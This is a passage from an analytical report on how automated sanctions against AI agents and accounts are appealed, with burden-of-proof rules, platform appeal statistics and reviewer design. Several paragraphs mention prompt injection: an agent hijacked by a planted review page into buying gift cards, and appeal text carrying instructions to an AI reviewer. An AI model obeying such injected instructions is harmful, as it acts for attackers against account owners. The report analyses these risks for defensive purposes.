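If a wrongful closure and a mistaken reinstatement are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, which matches the "more likely than not" standard of most civil cases. If the wrongful closure does four times as much harm, the threshold rises to 80%. In the earlier example of a detector checking a million agents, only 47% of the agents it flagged were abusive, so a flag alone would not meet even the 50% threshold.

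Much weaker evidence can justify a short pause. Suppose holding the workshop's payments for an hour costs the workshop €20 if the suspicion is wrong, and failing to hold them costs €400 if it is right. The marketplace then needs to be only about 5% sure to justify the hold. An accusation of a crime should require stronger evidence, because it can ruin someone's reputation even after they regain their account.

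These standards don't help if one side refuses to show its evidence. One possible solution is to require whoever holds a piece of evidence to produce it or lose the case. This rule is easy to apply and places the duty on the party that can most easily meet it. It would have helped the Houston teachers and the defendants in the Post Office cases. Some European dispute bodies already do something similar when they make default decisions against platforms that send them nothing.

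Taken literally, though, the rule rewards people for keeping no records, because a deployer that never switched on logging has nothing to produce. The duty should cover evidence that a party *should* have kept, and the enforcer should publish a list of that evidence before any dispute arises. The list can't be the same for everyone. A company with 500 agents can reasonably keep full logs and send cryptographic fingerprints of them to an outside party, but a hobbyist running OpenClaw at home will have only what the software saves by default.

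The penalty is also too severe. If the marketplace accidentally lost the login records for one order, a real thief could regain the account despite all the other evidence against them. A party that fails to produce a record should lose the point the record would have settled, and lose the whole case only if that point decides it. Under this rule, the marketplace could drop the fraud finding but still require a spending limit.

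A party can also comply without being helpful, for example by sending the reviewer a million lines of raw logs. Shi and DiFranzo note that a complete trace may expose private information, while a summary may leave out what a challenger needs. They suggest giving each audience its own version, linked to the same record. The workshop could receive a readable timeline of its own orders, and the reviewer could check that timeline against the full data, including any signals the marketplace has good reason to keep secret.

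Sometimes neither side has the relevant evidence. If the workshop's log didn't save the review page, only the attacker may have a copy, and the attacker won't produce it. The workshop should not lose automatically if its logging met the published requirements. The reviewer would have to decide using the log entry showing the visit, the fact that a stranger redeemed the codes, and the results of the marketplace's search for other victims. If the marketplace refuses to run that search, the reviewer should assume that the results would have supported the workshop.

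## What appeal data from platforms and AI companies show

Online platforms and AI companies have decided tens of millions of appeals, and some publish the results. They rarely record whether an AI agent was involved, but their figures are the best available guide to how often challenges to automatic sanctions succeed. The figures are much less useful for estimating how often the sanctions were wrong.

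### Four half-years at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a fuller record than OpenAI or Google. It reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025), 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026). Each update also gives the number of appeals and of "appeal overturns", which are the basis for the last three columns of the table.

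| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per ban | Overturns per appeal | Overturns per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

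In the latest period, Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day. Bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold from the previous half-year, but the number of bans overturned grew 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain why. Its detectors may have made more mistakes. Its reviewers may also have become better at finding mistakes, or more forgiving. Or a single faulty rule could have caused thousands of bans that reviewers later reversed as a batch.

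The kinds of ban may have changed too. Anthropic's first two updates described bans for breaking its Usage Policy, which covers what people do with its models. The two later updates add its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use the models. Anthropic does not say whether it also began counting more kinds of ban. A ban under the regional rules need not involve any misconduct. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (October 2026) reported complaints from people who had lost their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents. A passport shows its holder's nationality but not where they live, so some of these bans might be easy to reverse with a second document showing residence.

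The 11.4 million bans may not all have been automatic sanctions. Anthropic says its enforcement relies on classifiers, which are versions of Claude prompted or trained to detect particular violations. It does not say how many bans were issued without a person deciding the case.

### What OpenAI, Google and Apple publish

OpenAI and Google publish no comparable series. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports and several hundred government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) promises to reverse a sanction if an appeal succeeds, but gives no success rate. In November, ChatGPT users complained of a wave of bans without warning. Some had been paying $200 a month, and some lost access to years of chats and work files. 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) reported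 that OpenAI had not published how many accounts were involved.

OpenAI releases spreadsheets about its European users under the Digital Services Act. But the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI puts warnings in the "suspension" category and may record several actions for one piece of content. A success rate calculated by dividing successful complaints by suspensions would therefore mix people who lost their accounts with people who only got a warning.

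In its European report for 2024, OpenAI wrote that human agents typically review the individual violations that can lead to termination, and that human raters periodically check the output of its moderation software. The only measure of accuracy it gave was a 42% improvement in a moderation model on an internal test, which doesn't measure how many bans are wrong.

Google's reports don't help a user who has lost access to Antigravity either. In Google's *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025, the breakdown of government orders has columns for Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube but none for Gemini. *Public Data. Public Sources*, a collection of such disclosures on the campaign site No AI Lockout, cites a Google announcement that it had cut incorrect suspensions of advertisers by more than 80%. Without a starting figure, readers can't tell whether the rate fell from, say, 10% to 2%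 or from 1% to 0.2%.

Apple's developers are a closer parallel to the firms that deploy agents, because a developer who loses an Apple account can lose a whole business. According to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, Apple terminated 193,035 developer accounts in 2025, received 10,127 appeals and restored 499 accounts. So 5.2% of terminations led to an appeal, 4.9% of appeals succeeded, and Apple reversed 0.26% of terminations. In 2024, it restored 225 accounts after 8,132 appeals, a success rate of 2.8%, according to iClarified (2025).

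Apple's explanation is that most developers who appeal had lost their accounts for fraud. It gave fraud as the reason for all but 333 of the terminations in 2025. The explanation is plausible, since app stores attract a lot of fraud, but it is circular because it relies on Apple's own finding of fraud, which an innocent developer would be disputing.

Developers had much more success changing rejected apps than appealing removals. Apple received 26,305 appeals against app removals and restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. It also rejected about 2.1 million app submissions before publication and later approved 387,087 after an initial rejection. These figures are not directly comparable, because rejecting a submission is a much milder sanction than removing an app. Still, an agent's deployer who can fix the problem may have more success proving the fix than contesting the original decision.

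### Why neither ratio is the error rate

Neither 10.6% nor 0.37% is the share of Anthropic's bans that were wrong, though a critic of the company could misuse the higher figure that way and a defender the lower one.

The people who appeal are not a random sample of the people Anthropic bans. For at least 96% of bans in the latest period, nobody appealed. A spammer who loses one of a thousand accounts will usually open another. An innocent user has more reason to complain, but may not know how, think it worth the trouble, or may switch to a competitor instead. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user whose work had stopped said that the deactivation notice contained no appeal link, only a suggestion to contact the help centre. The user replied to the email, heard nothing and went to the forum. A less persistent user would not appear in the appeal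 statistics.

Reviewers also make mistakes, in both directions. Let $w$ be the share of appealed bans that really were wrong. Suppose that, as in the earlier cost calculation, reviewers correct a share $r$ of the wrong bans and mistakenly lift a share $g$ of the right ones. The share of appeals that succeed is then $v = rw + g(1-w)$, which gives

$$w = \frac{v-g}{r-g}$$

If reviewers lifted only half of the wrong bans and none of the correct ones, a $v$ of 10.6% would mean that 21% of appealed bans were wrong. If they lifted 80% of the wrong bans and 8% of the correct ones, only 3.5% of appealed bans would have been wrong. Anthropic doesn't publish the share of wrong bans its reviewers lift ($r$) or the share of correct bans they lift ($g$).

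Companies sometimes overturn sanctions that were correctly applied. Google restored the OpenClaw users in February, although most of them had broken the rule. A company may also give first-time offenders another chance or accept a promise to follow the rules. Counting these reversals as errors would make lenient companies look less accurate than strict ones.

Conversely, a count of successful appeals may leave out mistakes that a company corrects without waiting for an appeal. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status log, records that on 5 June an unspecified fault caused some accounts to be suspended incorrectly. OpenAI restored them and had emailed the users by the next morning.

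The overturns reported for a half-year don't necessarily relate to bans from the same period. An overturn in January may reverse a ban from December, and someone banned on 29 June had hardly any time to appeal before the half-year ended. Anthropic also publishes the number of appeals it receives, but not the number it decides. If 80,000 of the 398,000 appeals were still waiting at the end of June, reviewers had reversed about 13% of the appeals they had decided, rather than 10.6%.

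One person can file several appeals, so the success rate depends on whether duplicates are counted. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* lists 3,488 approved user appeals for its blogging service Tumblr, 3,935 rejected and 865 marked as duplicates. The success rate is 42% with the duplicates and 47% without them. Anthropic doesn't say how it treats repeat appeals.

### How many bans could be wrong

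If Anthropic's reviewers were always right and all the figures described the same bans, the remaining uncertainty would be about the people who stayed silent. Let $B$ be the number of bans, $A$ the number of appeals, $O$ the number of overturns, and $u$ the unknown share of unappealed bans that were wrong. The share of all bans that were wrong is

$$\frac{O + u(B-A)}{B}$$

About 11 million bans went unappealed in the first half of 2026, so a small change in $u$ matters far more than anything the appeals team did. The last column of the table compares how likely wrongly banned users were to appeal with how likely other banned users were.

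| Unappealed bans that were wrong | All bans that were wrong | Wrongly banned accounts | Wronged users' chance of appealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.37% | 42,000 | 32 times everyone else's |
| 1% | 1.3% | 152,000 | 9 times |
| 5% | 5.2% | 592,000 | Twice |
| 10.6% | 10.6% | 1.2 million | The same |
| 20% | 19.7% | 2.2 million | Half |

The 0.37% figure is right only if every wronged user appealed, which is hard to believe. The 10.6% figure is right if users who didn't appeal were wrongly sanctioned at the same rate as those who did, which would mean that innocent users were no more likely to appeal than spammers. That seems unlikely too, so the true rate may well lie between the two. It could exceed 10.6%, however, if many innocent users never received a usable notice while abusers who sell access to accounts appealed routinely. The formula allows any rate up to 97%, and although a rate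 that high isn't credible, the published numbers can't rule it out.

The lower figure is also somewhat uncertain. If reviewers were lenient and only 3.5% of appealed bans were actually wrong, as in the earlier example, the minimum would fall to about 0.12%.

Even the lower end is a lot of people. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, and some of those accounts will have belonged to businesses. Defending the process on the grounds that 99.6% of bans stood would treat the 11 million users who did not appeal as if they had admitted guilt. In its *Mathews* footnote, the Supreme Court made the same assumption about benefit denials that nobody appealed.

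### A random audit of unappealed bans

Anthropic could settle most of this by checking some of the bans that nobody appealed. It would select a random sample of accounts as it banned them and preserve their records then, because evidence could be lost later. After the usual time for appealing had passed, it would remove from the sample the accounts whose owners had appealed and have trained reviewers decide the remaining cases afresh.

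The reviewers shouldn't know which cases belong to the audit, because they may assume that a user who never appealed was guilty. Anthropic could mix the sample with ordinary appeals and add test cases with known answers, half of them innocent and half abusive. The test cases would show how often reviewers uphold a wrongful ban or lift a correct one, which would supply the missing values of $r$ and $g$. Two people should judge each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements.

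Suppose the audit covers 2,000 unappealed bans and finds that 40 were wrong. That is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 2.7%. Adding the 42,000 successful appeals gives an error rate of roughly 1.8% to 3% for all bans, far narrower than the range of 0.37% to 10.6%. The 2% rate would also mean that about 220,000 people wrongly lost their accounts and did not appeal. If the reviewers found no errors, the error rate among unappealed bans would probably be below 0.15%, or about 16,500 accounts.

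Having two reviewers check each of 2,000 cases would cost $80,000 at the $20 a review assumed earlier. A serious audit would need more cases, because an average can hide a bad detector. For example, bans for uploading known abuse images might almost always be right while bans for "unusual activity" were often wrong. If the "unusual activity" bans made up only 5% of the total, a sample of 2,000 would include about 100 of them. The auditor should therefore sample each kind of ban separately and weight the results by how common each kind is. Accounts used mainly by agents should be one of the groups.

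An auditor won't find every mistake from records alone. A reviewer who reads the logs of a hijacked agent may see the theft but not the hijacking, and a user who had permission from the support desk has the proof in their inbox. The auditor should write to everyone in the sample and invite them to explain. Most people probably won't answer, so the audit would still underestimate errors of this kind, but the replies would give some idea of how many can't be found in the logs.

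People who never asked for a review might reasonably object to strangers reading their conversations, although the company has already examined their accounts closely enough to ban them. The auditor could read only the material behind the ban and request more if that was not enough to decide. Wrongly banned users would also get their accounts back, which would partly compensate for the intrusion.

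Between audits, overturn rates can still signal problems. X's *DSA Transparency Report* says the company monitors its automated enforcement for sudden changes, including in complaint and overturn rates, and has engineers re-examine a system when they find one. By that standard, the jump in Anthropic's overturn rate from 3.3% to 10.6% deserves an investigation, whatever the cause.

### Europe's larger numbers

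European platforms must report on complaints, so there is far more data about them. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the law's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them.

Most decisions by social media platforms concern content, and restoring a harmless post carries little risk, so a platform can give the user the benefit of the doubt. Restoring an account that might belong to a criminal is more dangerous. The platforms' higher rate of successful appeals therefore doesn't mean they are three times as error-prone as Anthropic.

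Reversal rates also vary widely between platforms. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post based on official filings, Maynard found that very large platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome in the second half of 2025. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok, 67.1% at Amazon and 93.5% at the clothing marketplace SHEIN. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes.

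Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing in the data to "a self-graded error rate". The spread in rates across platforms is a good reason to doubt that. SHEIN may wrongly remove many listings, or its sellers may get listings back by adding a missing detail, which SHEIN could record as a reversal. YouTube's low rate is also hard to interpret. In the same six months, it suspended about 1.5 million users from its complaints process for filing manifestly unfounded complaints. It may receive an unusual number of baseless complaints, which would lower its reversal rate however good its original decisions were. It may also be too quick to dismiss complainants, and the totals fit both explanations.

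Very few users take their disputes to outside bodies. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in that half-year, roughly one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms had decided. The outside bodies ruled against the platforms in 85.5% of the disputes they decided. For the first half of 2025, the Commission had reported that such bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The number of default decisions is a likelier reason for much of the difference than the platforms' decisions becoming much worse within months.

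Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* counts these separately. The centre, one of the outside bodies certified under the DSA, handles disputes about six social media platforms. It asks the platform for the disputed content and may decide for the user by default if nothing arrives within 30 days. Its decisions from April 2025 to March 2026 were as follows.

| Decision | Number | Share of all decisions |
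|---|---|---|
| Upheld the platform after review | 1,193 | 12% |
| Overturned the platform after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 88% of all these decisions but 59% of those in which the centre reviewed the content. Even the 59% is a poor measure of wrongful sanctions, because most of the reviewed cases came from people who wanted a platform to remove something. The centre sided with them 63% of the time. It disagreed with the platform in 52% of reviewed cases where the platform had removed the user's own content, and in 35% of those about suspended accounts.

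### Account suspensions are the weakest data

The 35% figure comes from the cases most like an AI agent's suspension, but it is based on few decisions. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting requests to review account suspensions in June 2025. It has received more than 14,000 and found more than 5,000 eligible, but it obtained the content and made a reviewed decision in fewer than 150. About 5,000 of its 7,378 default decisions must have concerned accounts, judging by its totals for other kinds of dispute.

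Those 150 cases weren't a random sample, because the platforms determined which cases the centre could review. If they had been, the true rate for all eligible suspensions would probably be between 27% and 43%. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. The 35% would be too low for the remaining cases if platforms found it easier to locate the post behind a blatant violation, or were keener to defend that decision. It could also be too high, if the platforms had good evidence in the other cases but kept it in systems that the centre's requests didn't reach. Applying the earlier bounds calculation to these disputes gives a range from about 1% to 98%, so the true rate is unknown.

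The missing evidence has several causes. Some platforms told the centre that they couldn't find the content, even though the user had supplied all the details the platforms had agreed they needed. Others sent only the short biography from the user's profile. Some argued that the DSA's dispute process doesn't cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules. The centre rejects that argument.

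YouTube had a different objection during the centre's first reporting period. In *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, its spokesperson said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards YouTube needed to share users' data. The two have since agreed on how to share it, and YouTube has sent its first cases. If the objection was sincere, the earlier defaults were unrelated to whether YouTube's moderators were right.

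A default decision therefore shows that the enforcer failed to justify the suspension to an outsider when asked, but it is not evidence that the suspension was wrong. A user may reasonably hold that failure against the enforcer, but counting defaults with overturns in an error rate penalizes the platform twice for it.

### Whether platforms carry out the decisions

The outside bodies can't force a platform to comply, so a user who wins may still not get the account back. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues give figures from User Rights, a certified body in Berlin where some of them work. The final outcome matched its recommendation in 64.9% of cases overall, almost 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta.

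These shares include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to change, and what User Rights calls immediate remedies, in which the platform reverses its decision early and no ruling is needed. They therefore don't quite measure how often platforms honoured complainants' victories. A stricter measure is how often complainants got the restriction lifted or the reported content removed, which happened in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta.

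The gap between TikTok and Meta is probably too large for the quality of users' cases alone to explain. A user's prospects depended heavily on which company had imposed the sanction, even under the same law and before the same body. Early settlement varied as much, with immediate remedies making up more than half of the cases at one platform and around 2% at another.

Default decisions and poor compliance probably reinforce each other. In disputes over restricted content that User Rights expected the platform to provide, it decided 66% without enough information for a full review, nearly always in the user's favour. The platform can then dismiss the ruling because nobody examined the evidence that the platform itself withheld, leaving the user no closer to getting the account back.

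Appeals Centre Europe can't say how often users benefit from its decisions, because platforms do not consistently tell it. Civil society groups brought more than 1,000 of the disputes it reviewed about harmful posts. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them, but knew of only a handful in which the platform had then acted. TikTok did report implementing a decision in favour of a Romanian user it had suspended for hate speech.

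### From posts and people to agents

We can't infer much about agent appeals from overturn rates for posts, because a reviewer can usually read the disputed post. Appeals Centre Europe asks for the last piece of content that led to a suspension. There may be no such item when a platform suspends a tutor's agent for sending 140 messages in an hour, or blocks an agent over its fingerprint. A reviewer would need logs, account settings and perhaps a saved web page, and platforms that can't find a single post are unlikely to find these either.

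The European figures also leave out many of the people most likely to be innocent. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts. Eder and colleagues report that OPVT, Hungary's dispute body, rejected cases about accounts suspended after hacking because it found no decision that the user could challenge under the DSA. A hijacked agent's owner might well be turned away for the same reason, so a low overturn rate for account suspensions wouldn't be evidence that such owners are rarely suspended wrongly.

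Anthropic's and Apple's account figures are more relevant, but they count a spammer's throwaway login and a company's main account as one ban each, though banning the second may stop 500 agents and affect thousands of customers. A few wrongful bans could therefore cause most of the damage an enforcer does. None of the published figures cover the milder sanctions commonly used against agents, such as rate limits, fallbacks to weaker models and blocks by websites. Users often don't notice a fallback, so they don't appeal it.

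The findings about missing evidence and people's failure to appeal should carry over better than the rates, because they depend less on what the user did. Most people don't appeal a sanction, whether they are chatbot users or app developers. Apple's developers contested only about one termination in 20, even though their livelihoods were at stake. An outside reviewer who gets no records can't establish whether a sanction was right, however strong the case.

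Agents may change these statistics because they make appeals easy to write. Suppose abusers had used agents to contest every ban in the first half of 2026, tripling the number of unsuccessful appeals to Anthropic from 356,000 to 1,068,000. With the same 42,000 successful appeals, the success rate would have been 3.8% instead of 10.6%, even though Anthropic had wronged the same number of people.

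## Who reviews an appeal and what a successful one restores

A principal who appeals a sanction rarely gets to choose the reviewer. The workshop in Gdańsk whose agent bought €4,400 of gift cards might send the marketplace a saved web page, a matching log entry and a clear explanation, and still be refused by software that never opened the files. If the workshop reaches a competent reviewer and wins, the marketplace may unlock the account without telling the other companies it had warned about the suspected fraud.

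### Four kinds of reviewer

The cheapest reviewer is a second automated check. It answers in seconds, but it is useful only if it doesn't repeat the first system's mistakes. Suppose an independent check would catch 90% of wrongful sanctions, but 80% of those sanctions come from a cause that both systems share, such as a badly worded rule. The second check would miss those and catch 90% of the remaining 20%, which is only 18% of the total. In the earlier cost example, a review that corrected 80% of mistakes produced a net gain of $600 per contested case. A review that corrected 18% would save innocent principals $180 and let through $180 of harm, so there would be no net gain even if the review were free.

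Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) suggest building disagreement into the system, with separate functions and "contesting algorithms" modelled on adversarial legal procedure. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that AI agents reviewing scientific papers may share errors if they share a model, so their agreement can be weak evidence. He recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families.

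The enforcer's own staff can see the raw signals and ask colleagues what a rule means. But according to *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, platforms commonly handle appeals with the same tools and systems as the original decisions. This stops two teams from repeatedly lifting and reimposing the same penalty, but it also makes the original error more likely to go uncorrected. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) treats a reversal as the platform's own concession because the second review shares the first one's policy, training and tools.

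An outside body can question the rule itself. The best-known example is the Oversight Board, which makes precedent-setting decisions for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The board can study a few cases in depth, but TSPA considers it "clearly not scalable". When the enforcer pays for an outside body, the body's incentives depend on who chooses it. A body hired by the enforcer may lose the contract if it rules against the enforcer too often. Under the DSA, the user chooses, so a body that wants more cases has some reason to please users.

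A court can order the enforcer to produce evidence and comply with its ruling, but it is slow, as the Austrian phone customer found in her dispute with Dun & Bradstreet. An arbitrator, a private judge whose ruling both sides agree in advance to accept, is usually faster. But the enforcer normally writes the arbitration clause, and an arbitrator may order less disclosure than a court would.

| Reviewer | Independence | Speed | Cost | Access to evidence |
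|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second automated check | Low if it shares the first system's model or rules | Seconds | Cents | The enforcer's data, but often nothing from the principal |
| Enforcer's own staff | Limited, since their employer wrote the rule | Hours to weeks | About $20 in the earlier examples | Full, if the enforcer kept its records |
| Outside body paid by the enforcer | Depends on who chooses it | Weeks to months | More than an internal review | Whatever the enforcer sends |
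| Court or arbitrator | High for a court, less certain for an arbitrator | Months to years | Often more than the account is worth | Can order the enforcer to produce it |

### The complaints about Meta's appeals

In March 2026, Meta announced that AI would take over more of its moderation. Meta (2026) said people would "continue to play a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says that expert teams make the final decision on those appeals.

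Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, accusing her of fraud and deception. She appealed, but Meta rejected the appeal a week later and said she could not request another review. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, describes the appeal as automated. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

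In September, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a Facebook account holding 20 years of memories. *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that she could reach only AI chatbots. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post that cites CBC News, reported that Meta closed her appeal within minutes. She then paid $14.99 for a subscription with "enhanced support", but the support was another chatbot.

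Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told the Times that the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had asked about. This is a reasonable defence of the new tools, but it leaves unclear who read Hanson's appeal.

Both sides could be partly right. An employee may make the final decision out of the user's view and send a standard reply. Meta may also filter out some appeals before they reach an expert. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) promised "AI assistance for eligible cases" to speed up decisions, a phrase that could mean anything from sorting the queue to recommending a refusal. An answer within minutes is hard to reconcile with careful human review, but a week's wait doesn't show whether a person reviewed the appeal.

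The complaints are weak evidence of how common the problem is. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), the group behind the petition also offers account-recovery services, so it has an interest in the dispute. One commenter on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* said appeals felt like "a second automated step", but also said they could not verify other users' reports. In *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice*, Are (2025) found similar dissatisfaction with automated appeals at Instagram and TikTok among activists, sex workers and sex educators, groups that moderation affects unusually often.

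If software alone rejected Hanson's appeal in Portugal, Meta probably broke the DSA's rule on human involvement in complaints, but Ault, in Canada, can't rely on that rule. Meta could remove the doubt by stating in each refusal whether a person made the decision and what evidence that person saw.

### Experiments on what makes an appeal seem fair

Offering an appeal doesn't always make people feel better treated. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on different ways to contest a moderation decision. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made the decision seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control.

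*AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) points out a likely reason: the participants responded to hypothetical cases, and nothing they wrote could change the outcome. The experiment therefore shows only how people react to an appeal they lose, not how they would feel about one that got an account back.

In a later study, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, 267 people judged loan decisions. Explanations made the process seem more informative and a right to contest made it seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 21 people who let holiday homes, then asked 223 participants about a city looking for illegal rentals. Participants thought a human working with software was more able, better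 intentioned and more honest than software alone. The results may differ because people notice an official who takes part in every decision more than one who only checks doubtful cases.

The largest of these studies tested whether people value appeals because appeals correct mistakes. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) had 1,919 American job seekers choose between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems. The systems differed in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered an explanation, a human re-review and other safeguards.

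| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that an applicant chose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 percentage points |
| A human takes part in the decision | 27.2 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Applicants valued the re-review about as much when the system's error rate was 10% as when it was 30%, which suggests they wanted it for more than correcting mistakes. This fits Jerry Mashaw's argument that a hearing matters partly because it treats a person with respect. But Wang and colleagues told participants only that a re-review was available, not how well it worked. A company could therefore win customers with an appeal process that almost never changes the outcome. Test cases like those suggested for auditing Anthropic's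 bans would expose this where a satisfaction survey would not.

### Reviewers who defer to software

A human reviewer may simply agree with the machine. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people with an automated aid missed problems the aid had missed, and followed its bad advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. In Poland, job centre staff could change the category that software had assigned to an unemployed person. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2015 that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The software probably wasn't right about people's prospects over 99% of the time.

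An enforcer can measure how much its own reviewers defer to an automated system. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which the same people made parole decisions with and without an AI recommendation. A marketplace could give its reviewers old fraud cases, hide the fraud score in half of them and compare their decisions. If reviewers uphold far more wrongful suspensions when they can see the score, the marketplace should show it only after they have written down a provisional decision.

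AI can also help a reviewer without deciding the case. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes language models that explain a violation to the user and summarise the reply for a human. But the summary could omit the important detail, such as the workshop's mention of a hardware review site. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues against leaving moderation to a model that has only the written rules, because interpreting them takes deliberation and appeals, and AI "can only look backward". This objection is strongest for new kinds of behaviour, which include much of what agents do, and weaker for routine questions, such as whether two log entries came from the same device.

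Automated reviewers also create a security problem, because anyone can put instructions to the reviewing model in the text of an appeal, just as the attacker put them on the page that fooled the workshop's agent. In May 2026, according to Constantin, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. An AI system that can restore accounts should therefore not be able to change the owner's email address or phone number based only on a conversation.

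### How many reviewers an AI company would need

Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. If a person spent 15 minutes on each, the work would take 99,500 hours. A full-time employee works roughly 1,000 hours in half a year, so Anthropic would need about 100 reviewers. At $20 a review, this would cost about $8 million, or 70 cents for each of its 11.4 million bans. Reviewing every ban before it took effect would require about 2,850 people.

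Fifteen minutes is too short for a complicated agent case. If 5% of the appeals took two hours each, Anthropic would need about 134 reviewers. It would also need spare capacity, because mistakes come in bursts. If a faulty rule banned 20,000 innocent users in a weekend and they all appealed, that would add 5,000 hours of work. A team of 100 could spare only 500 hours every six months and would take five years to clear the backlog, while a team of 120 would take just over six weeks.

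If software granted the obvious appeals and people handled every refusal, automation could remove at most 11% of the work, because only 42,000 of the 398,000 appeals succeeded. Most of the money automation saves comes from refusing appeals, where a mistake also harms the appellant most. TSPA reports that platforms often limit automation in appeals to setting priorities, deciding low-impact cases and rejecting people who have abused the system.

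### Filtering mass and bad-faith appeals

Enforcers can reduce the workload by making appeals harder to file, and the best evidence comes from Reddit. Atreja and colleagues tested an appeal form in r/pics, a community with over 29 million members, for four months in 2022. Of 880 banned users who appealed, they assigned 438 to the normal process and 442 to a bot that asked them to fill in the form first. The form asked what they had done, which rule they had broken and how they would behave in future, and took most people about five minutes.

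Only 131 of the 442 finished it, so volunteer moderators had 70% fewer appeals to read. They granted 42 appeals from this group and 48 from the other group. People were much more likely to give up if they had written abusive messages or if their first message resembled past appeals that had failed.

The researchers concluded that roughly the same number of appeals succeeded with the form as without it. But so few succeeded that the form's true effect could be anywhere from cutting successes by about half to increasing them by nearly a quarter. Of the people who got the form, 24% heard from a moderator, compared with 60% of the others. The form may have put off people who struggled with English, but the researchers did not measure this.

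This form would also suit agent disputes badly because it assumes guilt. The workshop can't explain why it bought the gift cards, since an outsider caused the purchase, and an honest answer might look evasive. A better form would ask whether the appellant disputes the facts, the rule, the blame or the size of the penalty. Five minutes of typing also won't deter abusers who use agents. Atreja and colleagues expected that spam bots could not complete their form, but today's agents can fill one in at almost no cost.

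A fee that the enforcer refunds after a successful appeal would still cost a losing abuser money. Let $q$ be the appellant's own estimate of the chance of winning, $V$ the value of the account and $F$ the fee. Filing is worthwhile when

$$qV > (1-q)F$$

With a $10 fee, a spammer who has a 2% chance of recovering a $5 account would gain 10 cents and lose $9.80 on average, so the fee would deter them. A fraudster with the same chance of recovering a $10,000 account would still appeal. But an innocent hobbyist who values an account at $50, and has read that about 10% of appeals succeed, would expect to gain $5 and lose $9, and might give up. The fee favours people with valuable accounts and confidence in the process, whether or not they are innocent. The DSA also requires platforms' own complaint processes to be free of charge.

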